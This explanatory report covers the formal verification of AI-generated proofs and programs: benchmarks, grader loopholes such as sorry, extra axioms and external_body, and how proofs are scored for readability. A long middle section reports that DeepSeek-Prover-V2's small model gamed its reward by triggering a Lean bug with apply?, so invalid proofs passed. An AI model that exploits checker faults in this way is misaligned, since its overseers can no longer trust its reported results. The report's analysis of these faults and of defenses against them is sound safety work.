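| Dafny | A lemma without a proof | Its conclusion |
| Dafny | `{:extern}` | The contract of code written elsewhere |
| Dafny | `{:verify false}` | Everything in that declaration |
| Dafny | `decreases *` | Nothing, but the program may never finish |
| Verus | `assume`, `admit` | The stated condition, or everything that remains |
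| Verus | `external_body` | The function's contract, without checking its code |
| Verus | `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | Nothing, but the program may never finish |
| Lean | `sorry`, added axioms | The stated theorem |
| Lean | `partial`, `unsafe` | That the function need not pass the usual termination check |

The command `dafny audit` lists assumptions of this kind. Dafny does not verify included files by default, so a false lemma in one of them can go unnoticed unless the grader uses the option `--verify-included-files`. In older versions, the option `/noCheating:1` makes Dafny try to prove every assumption.

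For Verus, the grader can search the submitted parts for the constructs in the table and reject any that the task's author did not put there. Some of these constructs have legitimate uses. Verus's *Calling unverified code from verified code* recommends `external_body` for connecting verified code to the rest of a system, but warns that a wrong specification on that code can undermine Verus's guarantees. HAMR's *How GUMBO Contracts are Translated to Verus Contracts to Support Formal Verification* adds that only testing exercises such code, so a component that has passed verification still needs tests.

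In Lean, programs need the usual axiom check and an additional rule that pure mathematics doesn't need. SafeVerify rejects any function marked `partial` or `unsafe` because, according to Reservoir, such a function could loop forever and still have the required type.

### Benchmarks for proofs and code

The best-known benchmarks differ in which of the three pieces the AI has to write:

| Benchmark | Size | What the AI writes | Published result |
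|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | 782 Dafny programs | Proof annotations | 89% for the best model (2025) |
| Vericoding benchmark | 12,504 specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean | Code and proof | 82% in Dafny, 44% in Verus, 27% in Lean, counting a task if any model solved it (2025) |
| VERINA | 189 Lean tasks | Specification, code and proof | 15% for the best model when given the specification (2025) |
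| CLEVER | 161 Lean tasks | Specification, code and proof | 59 of 161 end to end (2026) |
| VeriContest | About 1,000 Rust tasks | Each piece separately, or all three | All proofs completed in Lean (2026) |

The 2025 figures are far below what current models can do. On DafnyBench, where the AI restores missing invariants and hints, the best score rose from 68 percent in June 2024 to 89 percent in 2025, and 97 percent of the tasks were solved by at least one of the models tested. Ma and colleagues made a harder version by removing the code as well, and the models they trained solved 93.5 percent of the tasks set aside for testing.

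The gap between languages in the vericoding benchmark reflects the tools as well as the models. Dafny's solver fills in many steps that a Lean proof has to spell out. Machine arithmetic makes Verus harder, and models have less Verus code to learn from. The benchmark also gave models only a few attempts, usually five, while current agents can run Lean any number of times.

*VeriContest* (2026) takes its problems from programming competitions and pairs each with a Rust solution and an expert-reviewed Verus specification. In May, it reported that the strongest model wrote correct code for 97.5 percent of the problems and a correct specification for 57 percent. When given both the specification and the code, the model completed 14 percent of the proofs. It produced a correct specification, code and proof for 7 percent of the problems.

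By October, Serbanuta and colleagues had translated the specifications and programs for every problem into Lean, which gave 1,325 theorems, and Claude Opus 5.5 had proved them all in about 35 hours. A typical proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20. The model could revise its proofs after seeing Lean's errors, while the May test had allowed only one attempt, so the two results are not quite comparable. But the improvement does not depend on Lean. When the team gave the same model up to ten attempts at each of the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, it solved 49 in Verus. Those Verus proofs were already online and may have helped, whereas no Lean proofs of these theorems existed for the model to copy.

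The translation into Lean needed care. The team tested 658 of the specifications on the benchmark's correct and deliberately wrong examples. The tests could not settle the other 349, so an AI agent reviewed some of these individually and sampled the rest. It found no weakened specification, but its review is weaker evidence than the kernel's check of the proofs.

Most of these tasks are short, self-contained functions, while real projects have long specifications and many interdependent parts. SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks based on real changes to Python projects, has a median specification of 117 lines, compared with 16 for DafnyBench. Ma and colleagues' models solved all the SWE-Proof tasks in their test set, compared with 56 percent for untrained models. Results on existing Verus projects are lower. *KVerus* (2026) reports a 51 percent success rate on tasks from whole repositories. Its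 system also verified 23 functions in a real operating system's memory manager.

When a task comes from a real project, a model can also cheat by using the original proof, which may still be in the project. Dalek Bench consists of 190 theorems about a widely used Rust cryptography library. Its grader rejects any solution that relies on the proofs removed from the task, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026).

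### Grading a specification that an AI wrote

A checker can verify code and proofs, but a generated specification can only be compared with the original description and, in a benchmark, with a reference specification written by someone else. CLEVER requires a Lean proof that the generated specification is equivalent to the reference. This strict test counts every error in the reference against the AI. It can also reject a valid specification when the description allows two reasonable readings. Sosso and colleagues' audit found 13 defensible specifications that differed from the reference for this reason.

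The effect on scores is large. Claude Opus 4.6 produced a specification that the agents judged valid for 159 of the 161 problems, but it could prove equivalence to the reference for only 67. Asking it to write several interpretations of each problem produced few additional matches. On tasks with sound references and other given parts, the best system got from description to verified program in up to 96 percent of cases, whereas CLEVER's original evaluation had reported one success in 161.

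VERINA is more flexible. It first has a language model try to prove that the generated and reference specifications agree. If that doesn't settle the question, and it usually doesn't, VERINA runs tests. Those tests need checking too. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) examined 469 specifications that had failed in a VERINA-style evaluation and found that the testing software had produced an error in 357 cases. These failures don't show whether the specifications were right. A grader should record them as unresolved, repair the test, and run it again before giving a score.

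## Using the checker as an automatic score in benchmarks and training

A proof assistant can grade thousands of proofs without human help. Benchmarks use it to report the share of problems that an AI system solves, and AI companies use its verdicts as rewards in training. Both uses have the same weaknesses as a single check, and training makes them worse because it changes the model to produce more of whatever passed.

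### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and an algorithm then makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, describe a typical version for Lean proofs. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks 256 formal statements that are difficult for the model but not hopeless.
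2. The model writes 32 candidate proofs of each statement.
3. Lean checks all 8,192 candidates. Each earns a reward of 1 if Lean accepts it and 0 if not.
4. The algorithm compares each candidate with the other 31 for the same statement, and adjusts the model to favor those that scored above the group's average.

If all 32 candidates fail, they get the same score, so the model learns nothing from them. But if one passes the checker because of a bug, it scores 1 and the rest score 0, and the algorithm makes the model more likely to repeat whatever that candidate did.

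Suppose that one attempt in 10,000 triggers such a bug. Someone who checks a single proof can almost ignore the risk. In a training round of 8,192 attempts, however, the chance of at least one false pass is 56 percent, and over ten rounds it is more than 99.9 percent. Once an attempt has been rewarded for triggering the bug, later attempts will probably trigger it more often.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 case

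The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025 in two sizes, a large model with 671 billion parameters and a small one with 7 billion. Ren and colleagues reported that the large model solved 49 of the 658 Lean problems then in PutnamBench. The small model solved 13 that the large model had not, bringing the total to 62. Under the heading "Skill Discovery by Reinforcement Learning", they noted that the small model often used two library functions about cardinal numbers that the large model did not use, and they printed two of its proofs.

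*DeepSeek-Prover V2* (Jiang, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, records that within a day readers saw something was wrong with both proofs. The proofs ignored most of the theorems' assumptions and relied on `apply?`, a tactic that searches the library and suggests theorems to a human user. If `apply?` finds nothing that finishes the goal, it inserts a placeholder so that the user can carry on.

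Lean normally warns about the placeholder, but in version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, the warning could disappear if the proof also contained a mismatch in universe levels, the labels that stop Lean's types from containing themselves. Lean then stopped before storing the theorem, so the kernel never checked it. Ammanamanchi and colleagues explain that the cardinal-number functions produced this mismatch. At least part of the newly discovered skill therefore came from triggering this bug.

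Rute (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, counts at least three bad proofs: these two and one for a miniF2F problem. That problem was in the validation half of the benchmark, so removing its proof lowers the validation score from 91.0 to 90.6 percent but doesn't change the headline score of 88.9 percent on the test half.

The corrected PutnamBench score is less clear. The total of 62 must fall by at least two. Later papers, including *Goedel-Prover-V2* and *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026), credit the large model with 47 problems instead of 49. The two printed proofs can't explain this change because they came from the small model. PutnamBench's maintainer was checking DeepSeek's proofs for the official leaderboard at the time, which may be how two more were removed.

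The usual axiom check would have exposed the problem by producing an error that the theorem did not exist. Running lean4checker alone would not have helped, since there was no stored theorem to reject. The missing warning did appear when a forum participant reran the miniF2F proof in a newer version, Lean 4.18.0.

### Do AI systems try to cheat the checker?

It is uncertain how much the small model had learned to rely on the bug. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the small model may have learned to exploit `apply?` while the large one did not, which would explain why the small model did better on some problems about cardinal numbers. But a search of DeepSeek's published miniF2F proofs found `apply?` in only one file. Rute was surprised not to see it more often, since the trick could have "solved" every problem. Thomas Zhu had already said in the same discussion that reward cheating is common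 in reinforcement learning and that a model needs to write `apply?` only once to discover the exploit.

There is also no evidence that the small model planned to deceive. It solved its 13 extra problems in a mode that produces code without written reasoning, so there is no record of why it used those steps.

In March 2026 de Moura said that AI systems sometimes try to cheat the checker. In December Breitner said the worry that agents might exploit bugs in Lean was theoretical. The only cases he had seen of agents doing this without being explicitly asked were publicity stunts, in which someone made an agent look sneaky.

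These statements are compatible if "cheat" includes what DeepSeek's model did. That model passed without valid proofs because Lean's front end had a fault and the pipeline did not check whether the kernel had accepted the proofs. Breitner's remark, by contrast, is about agents that choose to attack Lean, and his experience is good evidence that this is rare in ordinary use. It is weaker evidence about training, which mostly happens inside companies. Outsiders learned of the DeepSeek case only because the company published the proofs.

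Rute mentions a similar case from research on Graph2Tac, a system that had used an axiom that amounted to `False`. The researchers had not thought to check for this. Standard checks would have caught the problem in both known cases. There is no well-documented case of a model exploiting a kernel bug without being asked to, but a company that rewards proofs should still assume that its model will learn to exploit whatever the checker misses.

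### Making the reward harder to exploit

Banning `apply?`, as *LeanTree* does by default, stops only the exploit that uses it. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025) proposes adding canaries (statements known to be false) to the training problems. If Lean accepts a proof of one, the checker has a fault. Another version is to include both a statement and its negation and check whether Lean accepts proofs of both.

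Rute points out that a language model may not try to prove something blatantly false, so canaries have to look plausible. GasStationManager worries that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may end up with models that cheat only on other problems.

Rute suggests using a fast check during training, with stricter checks occasionally and for every published result. At the 20 seconds per proof mentioned earlier, running comparator on all 8,192 candidates would take about 45 hours on one processor core. But it only needs to run on candidates that the fast check accepts, and a sample of those may be enough to reveal a widespread exploit. If the two checks give different results, the developers should find out why before they continue training, since the model may already have learned from the false passes.

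A second AI model can also review the accepted proofs. GasStationManager gave DeepSeek's bad miniF2F proof to two leading models of the time, and both flagged the `apply?` line. But both also rejected a valid proof whose tactics they could not follow, so such rejections are better used to select proofs for closer checking than to set the reward.

### Settings that change a score

Benchmark scores are comparable only if the conditions were similar, and the number of attempts per problem often makes the biggest difference. A problem counts as solved if any attempt passes. DeepSeek's large model solved 61.9 percent of the miniF2F test problems with one attempt each, 82.4 percent with 32 (written "pass@32"), and 88.9 percent with 8,192.

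The label "pass@32" can be ambiguous because it may cover up to 96 proofs when the model can correct itself. Bohan Lyu, one of the developers of Goedel-Prover-V2, explained on the forum that if all 32 initial proofs fail, the model reads Lean's errors and revises each proof, repeating this once if necessary. According to *Pythagoras-Prover*, self-correction raised Goedel-Prover-V2's PutnamBench score at pass@32 from 43 problems to 57.

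The version of Lean affects which problems a model can attempt. Ren and colleagues left out nine PutnamBench problems that did not work in Lean 4.9.0, but still gave the score out of 658. On CombiBench, they could use only 77 of the 100 problems. The model solved 12, which is 12 percent of the full benchmark but almost 16 percent of the problems it attempted. The problem statements also included the correct answers, so the model only had to prove them.

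The version of the benchmark matters too. Ammanamanchi and colleagues list five widely used variants of miniF2F, which have different corrections and sometimes different test sets. Researchers often don't report which one they used.

Limits on time, memory and axioms can make a valid proof fail. One of DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions passes but needs a lot of memory to check. Eleven of Kimina-Prover's published solutions use native evaluation, so they fail if the rules allow only the three standard axioms. GasStationManager examined one of these with an AI model's help and found it used native evaluation only to count the members of a small set. A strict axiom rule may therefore reject harmless solutions.

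A false statement can't be proved, so graders also have to decide whether a disproof counts as a solution. If it does, the statement may be one of the easiest problems in the set.

AI systems can pick up benchmark answers from training data or the web. PutnamBench was published without proofs to reduce the risk that solutions would leak into training data. According to Reservoir, accepted LeanEval solutions become public after two months unless the submitter keeps them private, so a later system with web access could find them. LeanEval's rules also allow solutions to import large libraries, including one on the classification of finite simple groups. A new entrant may therefore be able to cite a theorem that earlier entrants had to prove or avoid.

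If a problem file states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof and the solver can import that file, the solver can cite the unproved theorem as its proof. An axiom check catches this, but Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend preventing it with `proof_wanted`, a Lean command that states a theorem without making it available for use.

### How faulty statements distort a score

Benchmark statements can be misformalized, as described earlier, and this can move a score in either direction. Let m be the share of faulty statements, p the solve rate on sound ones and q the solve rate on faulty ones. Then

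reported score = (1 − m)p + mq

The table shows the result for a system that solves 80 percent of sound problems:

| Faulty statements (m) | Solve rate on faulty statements (q) | Reported score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 72% |
| 10% | 80% | 80% |
| 10% | 100% | 82% |
| 30% | 0% | 56% |
| 30% | 100% | 86% |

The error in the score is m(q − p), so faulty statements lower the score if they are harder than the sound ones and raise it if they are easier. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found both effects. Two models solved none of 20 problems with proven faults that made them unprovable. After the team corrected the statements, one model solved three and the other solved two. But scores were lower than on the original ProofNet when the team used a corrected version that repaired weakened statements.

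Faulty statements can also reverse a ranking. Suppose 10 percent of the statements in a benchmark are faulty. System A solves 70 percent of the sound statements and 20 percent of the faulty ones, while system B solves 68 percent of the sound statements and 60 percent of the faulty ones. A is better at the intended problems, but it scores 65 percent overall and B scores 67.2 percent.

A reader who knows only the reported score and m, the share of faulty statements, can work out a range for p, the true solve rate on sound statements. If the reported score is 72 percent and 10 percent of the statements are faulty, p is between 69 and 80 percent. *ProofGate* proposes a stricter count, which combines checks of the axioms and tactics with tests of whether the formal statement is false or differs from the informal one. These tests help most if the grader removes faulty problems from both the total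 and the solved problems. If the grader removes them only from the solved problems, the score becomes (1 − m)p, which is too low.

The formula is especially useful for open problems, where p is tiny. If 14 percent of the statements are faulty, and a system solves 1 percent of the sound ones and 10 percent of the faulty ones, about 62 percent of its passes come from faulty statements. AlphaProof's results on *Formal Conjectures*, mentioned earlier, fit this pattern.

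### Where the main benchmarks stand

| Benchmark | Standing in 2026 | How submissions are checked |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | About 90% of the test half for fairly small specialized models (June) | Each team checks its own proofs |
| PutnamBench | 672 of 672 Lean problems (August) | The maintainers check proofs for the leaderboard, some with SafeVerify |
| *Formal Conjectures* | No useful overall percentage | Solvers and outsiders check proofs against the public statements |
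| LeanEval | 264 problems for the leading system (late 2026) | The organizers run comparator with Lean's kernel and nanoda |

Older benchmarks no longer distinguish strong systems. *Pythagoras-Prover* reports that a model with 4 billion parameters scored 86.1 percent on miniF2F with 32 attempts, higher than DeepSeek's large model had scored a year earlier. By October 29, 2026, four models had scored 100 percent on Vals AI's *ProofBench* (2026), a set of graduate-level problems.

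Progress on PutnamBench was even faster. George Tsoukalas, one of the benchmark's creators, reported that the methods they tested solved one of its 640 Lean problems when it appeared in July 2024. Logical Intelligence's Aleph prover had solved 637 of 672 by December 2025 and all of them by August 2026. A false statement has no proof, so this perfect score suggests that none of the 672 is false, though some could still be weaker than the original problems.

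*Formal Conjectures* contains open problems, solved problems, and simple tests of its own definitions, so the percentage proved would depend mostly on the mix. It is more informative to look at which open problems have been resolved, such as the Jacobian conjecture, and whether people have confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended problem.

LeanEval began in June 2026 with theorems that are hard to formalize, most of which had already been proved. ByteDance's Seed Prover led an early version of the Lean leaderboard with 45 solved problems. Axiom's system now leads with 264, including Mostow's rigidity theorem and the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl had already proved.

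LeanEval has the strictest verification of the four, but its ranking is not a controlled comparison. Participants choose what to submit and how much to spend, and they may have human help. Lean FRO describes one submission, the 1.2-million-line proof on the unit distance problem, as "human-in-the-loop". The organizer also typically dropped a candidate problem if a single query to Aristotle could solve it, and Lean acknowledges that this handicaps Aristotle on the leaderboard.

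### What a score of 0 or 1 leaves out

Epoch AI notes that ProofBench gives no partial credit. Neither do most other theorem-proving benchmarks, so a proof missing only one small lemma gets the same 0 as nonsense. DeepSeek addressed this in training by turning the intermediate steps of hard theorems into separate problems, so the model could earn a reward for each. A benchmark could do the same, but someone would have to choose the steps in advance. Otherwise, a system could collect points for easy lemmas that do not help prove the theorem.

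Binary scores also give every problem equal weight. Logical Intelligence spent about $74 per PutnamBench problem on average, but $1,469 on the most expensive one. Cost is only a rough measure of difficulty, but it can distinguish systems with the same score. Of the models that tied on ProofBench, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $0.56 per problem and Claude Fable 5.1 $2.70.

A score of 0 also does not show why an attempt failed. The mathematics may be wrong, or the model may have had a good argument and written it badly in Lean. *Magenta* (2026) uses a language model to classify these failures. The classifier is given the informal solution, the Lean code and the error message, and it reports a mathematical error only if the informal reasoning is false or insufficient and the message exposes the flaw. It counts timeouts, missing lemmas and all ambiguous cases as coding errors. Its count of mathematical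 errors is therefore probably too low, but even a rough division helps developers decide whether a model needs to improve at mathematics or at writing Lean.

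## What a passed check leaves ungraded: readability and value to people

A proof that teaches its readers something and a proof that nobody can follow both score 1 if Lean accepts them. For example, this one-line proof shows that the product of three consecutive whole numbers is always divisible by 3:

```
theorem three : ∀ x : ZMod 3, x * (x + 1) * (x + 2) = 0 := by decide
```

`ZMod 3` contains the possible remainders after division by 3 (0, 1 and 2), and `decide` makes Lean check all three cases. A teacher would instead explain that every third number is a multiple of 3, so any three in a row include one. The same explanation shows that the product of k consecutive numbers is divisible by k. The Lean proof covers only k = 3, and nothing in it suggests the general fact.

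### What mathematicians want besides the truth

The classic defense of explanation is Thurston's 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*. Thurston measures mathematicians' success by whether their work helps people understand mathematics and think about it more clearly. He applies this standard to the dispute over Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken's 1976 proof of the four-color theorem, which used a massive computation to show that four colors are enough for any map. In his view, the people who complained wanted to understand why the theorem was true, and few of them doubted that it was.

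Thurston's main evidence comes from early in his own career, when he quickly proved several dramatic theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers. Within a couple of years, mathematicians were advising each other to stay out of the field because he was "cleaning it out", and graduate students stopped studying it, though plenty of interesting questions remained. Thurston blamed his papers, which were very hard for newcomers to learn from. He also blamed his assumption that people just wanted answers, because they also wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for their own theorems. When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he mailed out notes in which he tried to convey how he thought, and about 1,200 people signed up for them.

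This is one person's recollection, and fields also go out of fashion for other reasons. But it shows how correct theorems can discourage research if they arrive quickly and in a form few people can read. AI can now produce such theorems much faster than Thurston did.

Thurston was replying to an article by Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who wanted a clearer separation between rigorous and speculative work. In their *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, they answer that understanding has many levels and that Thurston describes the kind a teacher might want to give students. They add that he may manage well with informal channels but, as a mathematician of extraordinary power, should be careful about assuming that others can.

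William Thurston called formalizing mathematics by computer a "very worthwhile project", but he thought formal proofs were "out of reach and mostly irrelevant" for the time being because mathematicians had good human ways of checking each other's work. Formal proofs are no longer out of reach, and human checking can't keep up with hundreds of AI-written papers at once.

*Truth, Beauty, and the Machine*, an essay from November 2026, describes a thought experiment in which a machine produces a valid but opaque proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1990. Mathematicians would have learned that the theorem was true, but they would still have had to discover everything that made Andrew Wiles's proof important, because its methods mattered far more to number theory than the theorem did.

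*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* calls the work left over in such a case an "understanding debt". Until someone understands why a method works, nobody can apply it to other problems. The essay adds that mathematicians get little credit for doing this work, because a guide to someone else's proof does not count as a theorem. AI systems may also learn to transfer methods between problems, which would make human understanding less necessary in practice but would not give people the understanding they wanted.

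### The case for certainty alone

Other mathematicians put reliability first. Hales writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and "its unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". His view is unsurprising, since he waited years for referees to check a proof and then spent more than a decade having it formalized.

Small doubts add up when results depend on each other. Suppose a theorem relies on 100 earlier results, each with an independent 99.9 percent chance of being right. The chance that all 100 are right is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. A complete formal proof leaves doubt only about the statement and the checker. The danger is smaller in practice than this calculation suggests, because mathematicians can often repair a faulty step once someone finds it, and a theorem can be true even if its published proof is wrong.

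Certainty also has practical uses for people who do understand the mathematics, as in Taylor's practice of formalizing long papers in stages.

A check is therefore more valuable when there was more doubt about the result. For this reason, Avigad and colleagues see little point in merely confirming established theorems but accept that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes formalization was useful. Their position is closer to Hales's than it first appears, because most AI-written results are new and nobody has had time to become confident in them.

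### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Fermat's Last Theorem is the best test of these views because almost everyone already believed it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents produced a complete Lean proof in August 2026. They proved about 30,300 theorems, nearly all of which went into the final proof, which is 13 million lines long. A human, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to work on next. At first the agents lost track of the project and stopped cooperating. They succeeded using Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a graph of the theorems still to be proved and a description of each one in ordinary language.

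Kevin Buzzard, whose own project to formalize the theorem began in 2024, called the result an "extraordinary autoformalization achievement" in a statement for Anthropic. But on his blog, in Xena's *FLT* (2026), he wrote that mathematically it "tells us essentially nothing". He was already 99.9 percent sure that the proof was right, and as far as he could tell, the formalization faithfully follows the early literature and adds nothing to it.

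The Fermat work shows that AI can formalize thousands of pages of difficult mathematics, and Buzzard expects this to make refereeing much less painful. He is also curious about what machines will find in the Langlands program, a large area of number theory where he suspects some published arguments are incomplete. Papers there sometimes assume results "known to the experts", and formalization would force their authors to state exactly what they are assuming. On this view, the Fermat work is valuable mostly because the same methods can be applied to less certain theorems.

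Buzzard has no plans to stop his own project. He promised his funder that he would add fundamental objects of modern number theory to Mathlib and create a document that lets people explore a modern version of the proof. Claude's proof follows an older version, from a 1995 exposition by Henri Darmon, Fred Diamond and Richard Taylor. Buzzard doubts Anthropic will write such a document for the modern version. Anthropic did publish a written walk-through and web pages for browsing the code, which Buzzard found easier to use than Lean's editor. Anthropic does not think a formal proof should replace an explanation that people can understand.

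Opinions differ more on whether the code is useful to others. In the statement for Anthropic, Buzzard said that AI formalizations are now "robust enough to be built upon". Six weeks later he and his co-authors wrote that this formalization probably has little ongoing value. Both can be true, because Claude's agents built many layers of theory on each other's work, which would have failed if the lower layers had been badly wrong, but a layer that supports one proof may not suit anyone else's.

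The code gives some reasons to expect this. It covers many results only in special cases, and Anthropic states that most of it is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept. In *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*, Asher (2026) used AI agents to compare selected parts of the code with the papers they came from. Some intermediate results apply only to Frey curves, the curves that a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem would produce. Others match their sources closely, and some use different definitions. None of the differences Asher investigated turned out to be an error, though they do make the code harder to reuse.

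Claude's proof also shows why reusable code is valuable. Its main argument works only for prime exponents of 17 and above. Mathematicians had already formalized the theorem for regular primes, which include every odd prime below 37, so Claude could build on their work for the smaller odd primes instead of proving those cases from scratch.

### Trying to read the Riemann hypothesis proof

The Fermat formalization had decades of papers and lectures to explain it, but the Riemann hypothesis proof came with almost no explanation. Levent Alpöge announced that a prose version would be over 250,000 pages long, the figure mentioned earlier, but admitted three days later that this was a joke. According to *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026), the real length is about 60,000 pages, and Alpöge expects most of it to prove unnecessary. Reading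 all of it at 50 pages a day would take more than three years.

People began writing explanations almost at once. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an illustrated online atlas, divides the argument into 14 components and links each step to the Lean code. Its outline is surprisingly short:

1. A hard calculation in number theory shows that certain weighted sums over primes can't rise above a given bound.
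2. If the zeta function had a zero with real part greater than 1/2, these sums would break the bound.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line where the real part is 1/2, so there can't be any on the other side either.

Lean has separately checked that the bound implies the hypothesis, so a reader can study the last two steps without first working through the calculation behind the bound.

With help from three companies' AI systems, Rubinstein wrote a more detailed working guide to the zeta function case in the style of traditional number theory. The second draft, dated two days after the announcement, has 265 pages. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, then reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not fully prove. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation that also leaves the essential arithmetic bound unproved.

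These results are quick and useful, but they mostly explain how the bound leads to the theorem. The new ideas are in the bound itself, which remains the hardest part to read. Three days after the Lean community certified the proof, mathematicians proposed a Polymath project (an open online collaboration) with a fully readable proof as one of its goals.

A formal proof makes this kind of work easier because readers can start anywhere, assume that earlier steps are correct, and concentrate on why they work. With an unchecked 60,000-page argument, they would have to worry that the part they were studying was wrong. An AI-written explanation still needs checking, because Lean has checked only the code and a fluent summary can misdescribe it.

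### Length, structure and speed

A grader can't measure understanding automatically, but it can easily count some properties of code, most obviously length. People who shorten Lean proofs call it golfing. Golfing removed more than half of the 24-dimensional sphere-packing proof. The compact edition of the Riemann proof has 112,827 lines, including lines that are not code, about 1/150 as many as the original, which was released five days earlier.

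Shortening on this scale can remove detours and make the structure of an argument visible, but beyond a certain point it makes a proof harder to read. The more readable edition of the Riemann proof, for example, is several times as long as the compact one. The proof with `decide` above is very short but gives no explanation of why its statement is true. If developers rewarded a model only for short proofs, it would probably learn to compress its code and use automation that hides the argument.

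Line counts are also easy to compare unfairly. Without automatically generated text, the Fermat code has about 10.5 million lines, or about 356 for each of its 29,511 main theorems, compared with about 8 per theorem in Mathlib. But if the roughly 533,000 small lemmas in the Fermat files also count as theorems, the average falls to 19 lines. A grader who publishes such a figure should explain which lines and theorems it includes.

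Modularity means that someone can understand or replace one part without studying the rest. The number of files is a poor measure of it. The original Riemann archive has 175,187 files averaging only 99 lines, yet nobody found it easy to read. A better test is to pick an important intermediate theorem and count the definitions and results a reader needs to understand its statement. The bound in the Riemann proof is modular in one respect, because people could state it separately and check what follows from it.

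A grader can also measure reuse by counting how many of a project's theorems serve more than one purpose and, later, how many outside projects cite them. High internal reuse is a weak sign of value, since a technical lemma may appear in thousands of proofs that nobody else needs. Citations from outside projects are better evidence, but they take time to accumulate, and famous theorems attract attention for other reasons.

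Compile time matters to everyone who builds on the code, though a proof that compiles quickly may still be impossible to follow. The Fermat proof takes nearly 20 times as long to compile as Mathlib but has only about five times as many lines, so it takes more than three times as long per line. The comparison is fair only if both run on the same machine with the same settings.

None of these measures replaces asking people to use the code. The sphere-packing team described earlier in effect ran such a test when it gave up on the AI-written code. Its members knew the mathematics and had a real use for the code, so their judgment deserves weight, but they were not neutral. Avigad and colleagues accuse the company that wrote the code of having tried to "hijack" the project. In a fairer test, several experts would extend both AI-written and human-written code without being told which was which,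 and the time they took would be recorded.

In an August talk, *Verification, Formalisation and Canonisation*, Hariharan (2026) treated the sphere-packing project as a case of "canonising" a result that a machine had already verified. The separate word is useful because producing a reference version that others will build on is a different job from checking a theorem and takes a different skill.

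### What Mathlib asks for

Mathlib has the most developed standards for such reference code. A slogan in Lean Community's *Mathlib's values* is that having no placeholders is "a starting point, not an end point". Mathlib's expert reviewers look for:

- definitions that mean what a mathematician would expect;
- definitions general enough for many fields;
- theorems with the weakest assumptions and strongest conclusions that are practical;
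- code that is unlikely to need repair when Lean or the rest of the library changes.

For example, Mathlib's theory of calculus also works for the p-adic numbers, which number theorists use as an alternative to the real numbers. Contributors try to remove assumptions that a theorem doesn't need, so that people who cite it later have less to prove. The Fermat code is less general because it treats special cases.

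These standards work well for a library but less well as a general measure of quality. A research paper may claim only a special case, and a grader should not mark it down for proving exactly that. Generality can also make code harder to read. A student learning what a derivative is may find a calculus textbook's definition more helpful than one that covers the p-adic numbers. Thurston lists seven ways of thinking about the derivative, including a slope, a speed and a best linear approximation. He warns that translating such ideas into precise formal definitions tends to erase the differences between them.

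Mathlib's reviewers are also short of time. According to The Next Web, the library had around 3,000 open pull requests (proposed changes) in September 2026, with more than 600 in the review queue. It did not accept reviews by AI, and its reviewers were reluctant to look at AI-written code because most such submissions were poor. Splitting the Fermat code into 500-line pieces would add about 21,000 pull requests to the queue. A new proof's absence from Mathlib is therefore weak evidence of its quality, because the proof may be badly written, too specialized, or still waiting for review.

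Accepting AI reviews would shorten the queue, but Mathlib's users rely on experts to judge whether its definitions make sense. AI reviewers could more safely handle the parts of a review that are easy to check, such as finding an unnecessary assumption and proving the result without it.

### Code that has to last

When Mathlib's maintainers accept code, they take responsibility for keeping it working indefinitely. This is a good reason to refuse code that nobody understands, even if it is correct today. Nobody has to maintain a one-time certificate in this way. Anyone can keep the exported proof with a record of the software versions and recheck it years later without updating the source.

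Verified programs are more likely to need changes because their users want new features and security fixes. If the program is clear, an unreadable proof may not matter much, since AI can try to write another one after each change. But if nobody understands why the program works, people will struggle to decide what a change should do or to write the new specification. A grader can test how maintainable the program is by making a small, realistic change and recording how much of the code and proof someone has to rewrite. The result will depend on which AI tools are available, so the grader should name them when reporting it.

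### Giving separate marks

*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* divides a referee's work into five questions: whether the argument is correct, whether it proves what the paper claims, whether the result matters, whether other people can understand and use it, and who deserves credit. A proof assistant fully settles the first question and partly settles the second, but it can't settle the other three.

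A grader should not combine these answers into one score. If correctness and readability each counted for half, a beautifully written false proof would get the same mark as a correct proof that nobody could read. Correctness should instead be a condition, reported as passed, failed or unresolved, along with the exact statement and axioms. The other marks can then describe what a correct proof offers:

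| Mark | Fermat formalization | Riemann hypothesis proof |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Passed | Passed |
| Match with the intended statement | Mathlib's existing statement | Mathlib's existing statement |
| New mathematical result | No | Yes |
| Explanation for people | Extensive, in the earlier literature | Partial, with the main bound still hard to follow |
| Code that others can reuse | Some, but many results cover only special cases | Little in the original archive, which has no comments |

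A brief comment is more useful here than a number because it shows what is missing. The Fermat formalization would get a low mark for new mathematics, although its purpose was to verify an old theorem. A grader should choose in advance which marks matter for the task. Someone who needs a reliable answer may care only about the first two rows, while a journal or a library needs the others.

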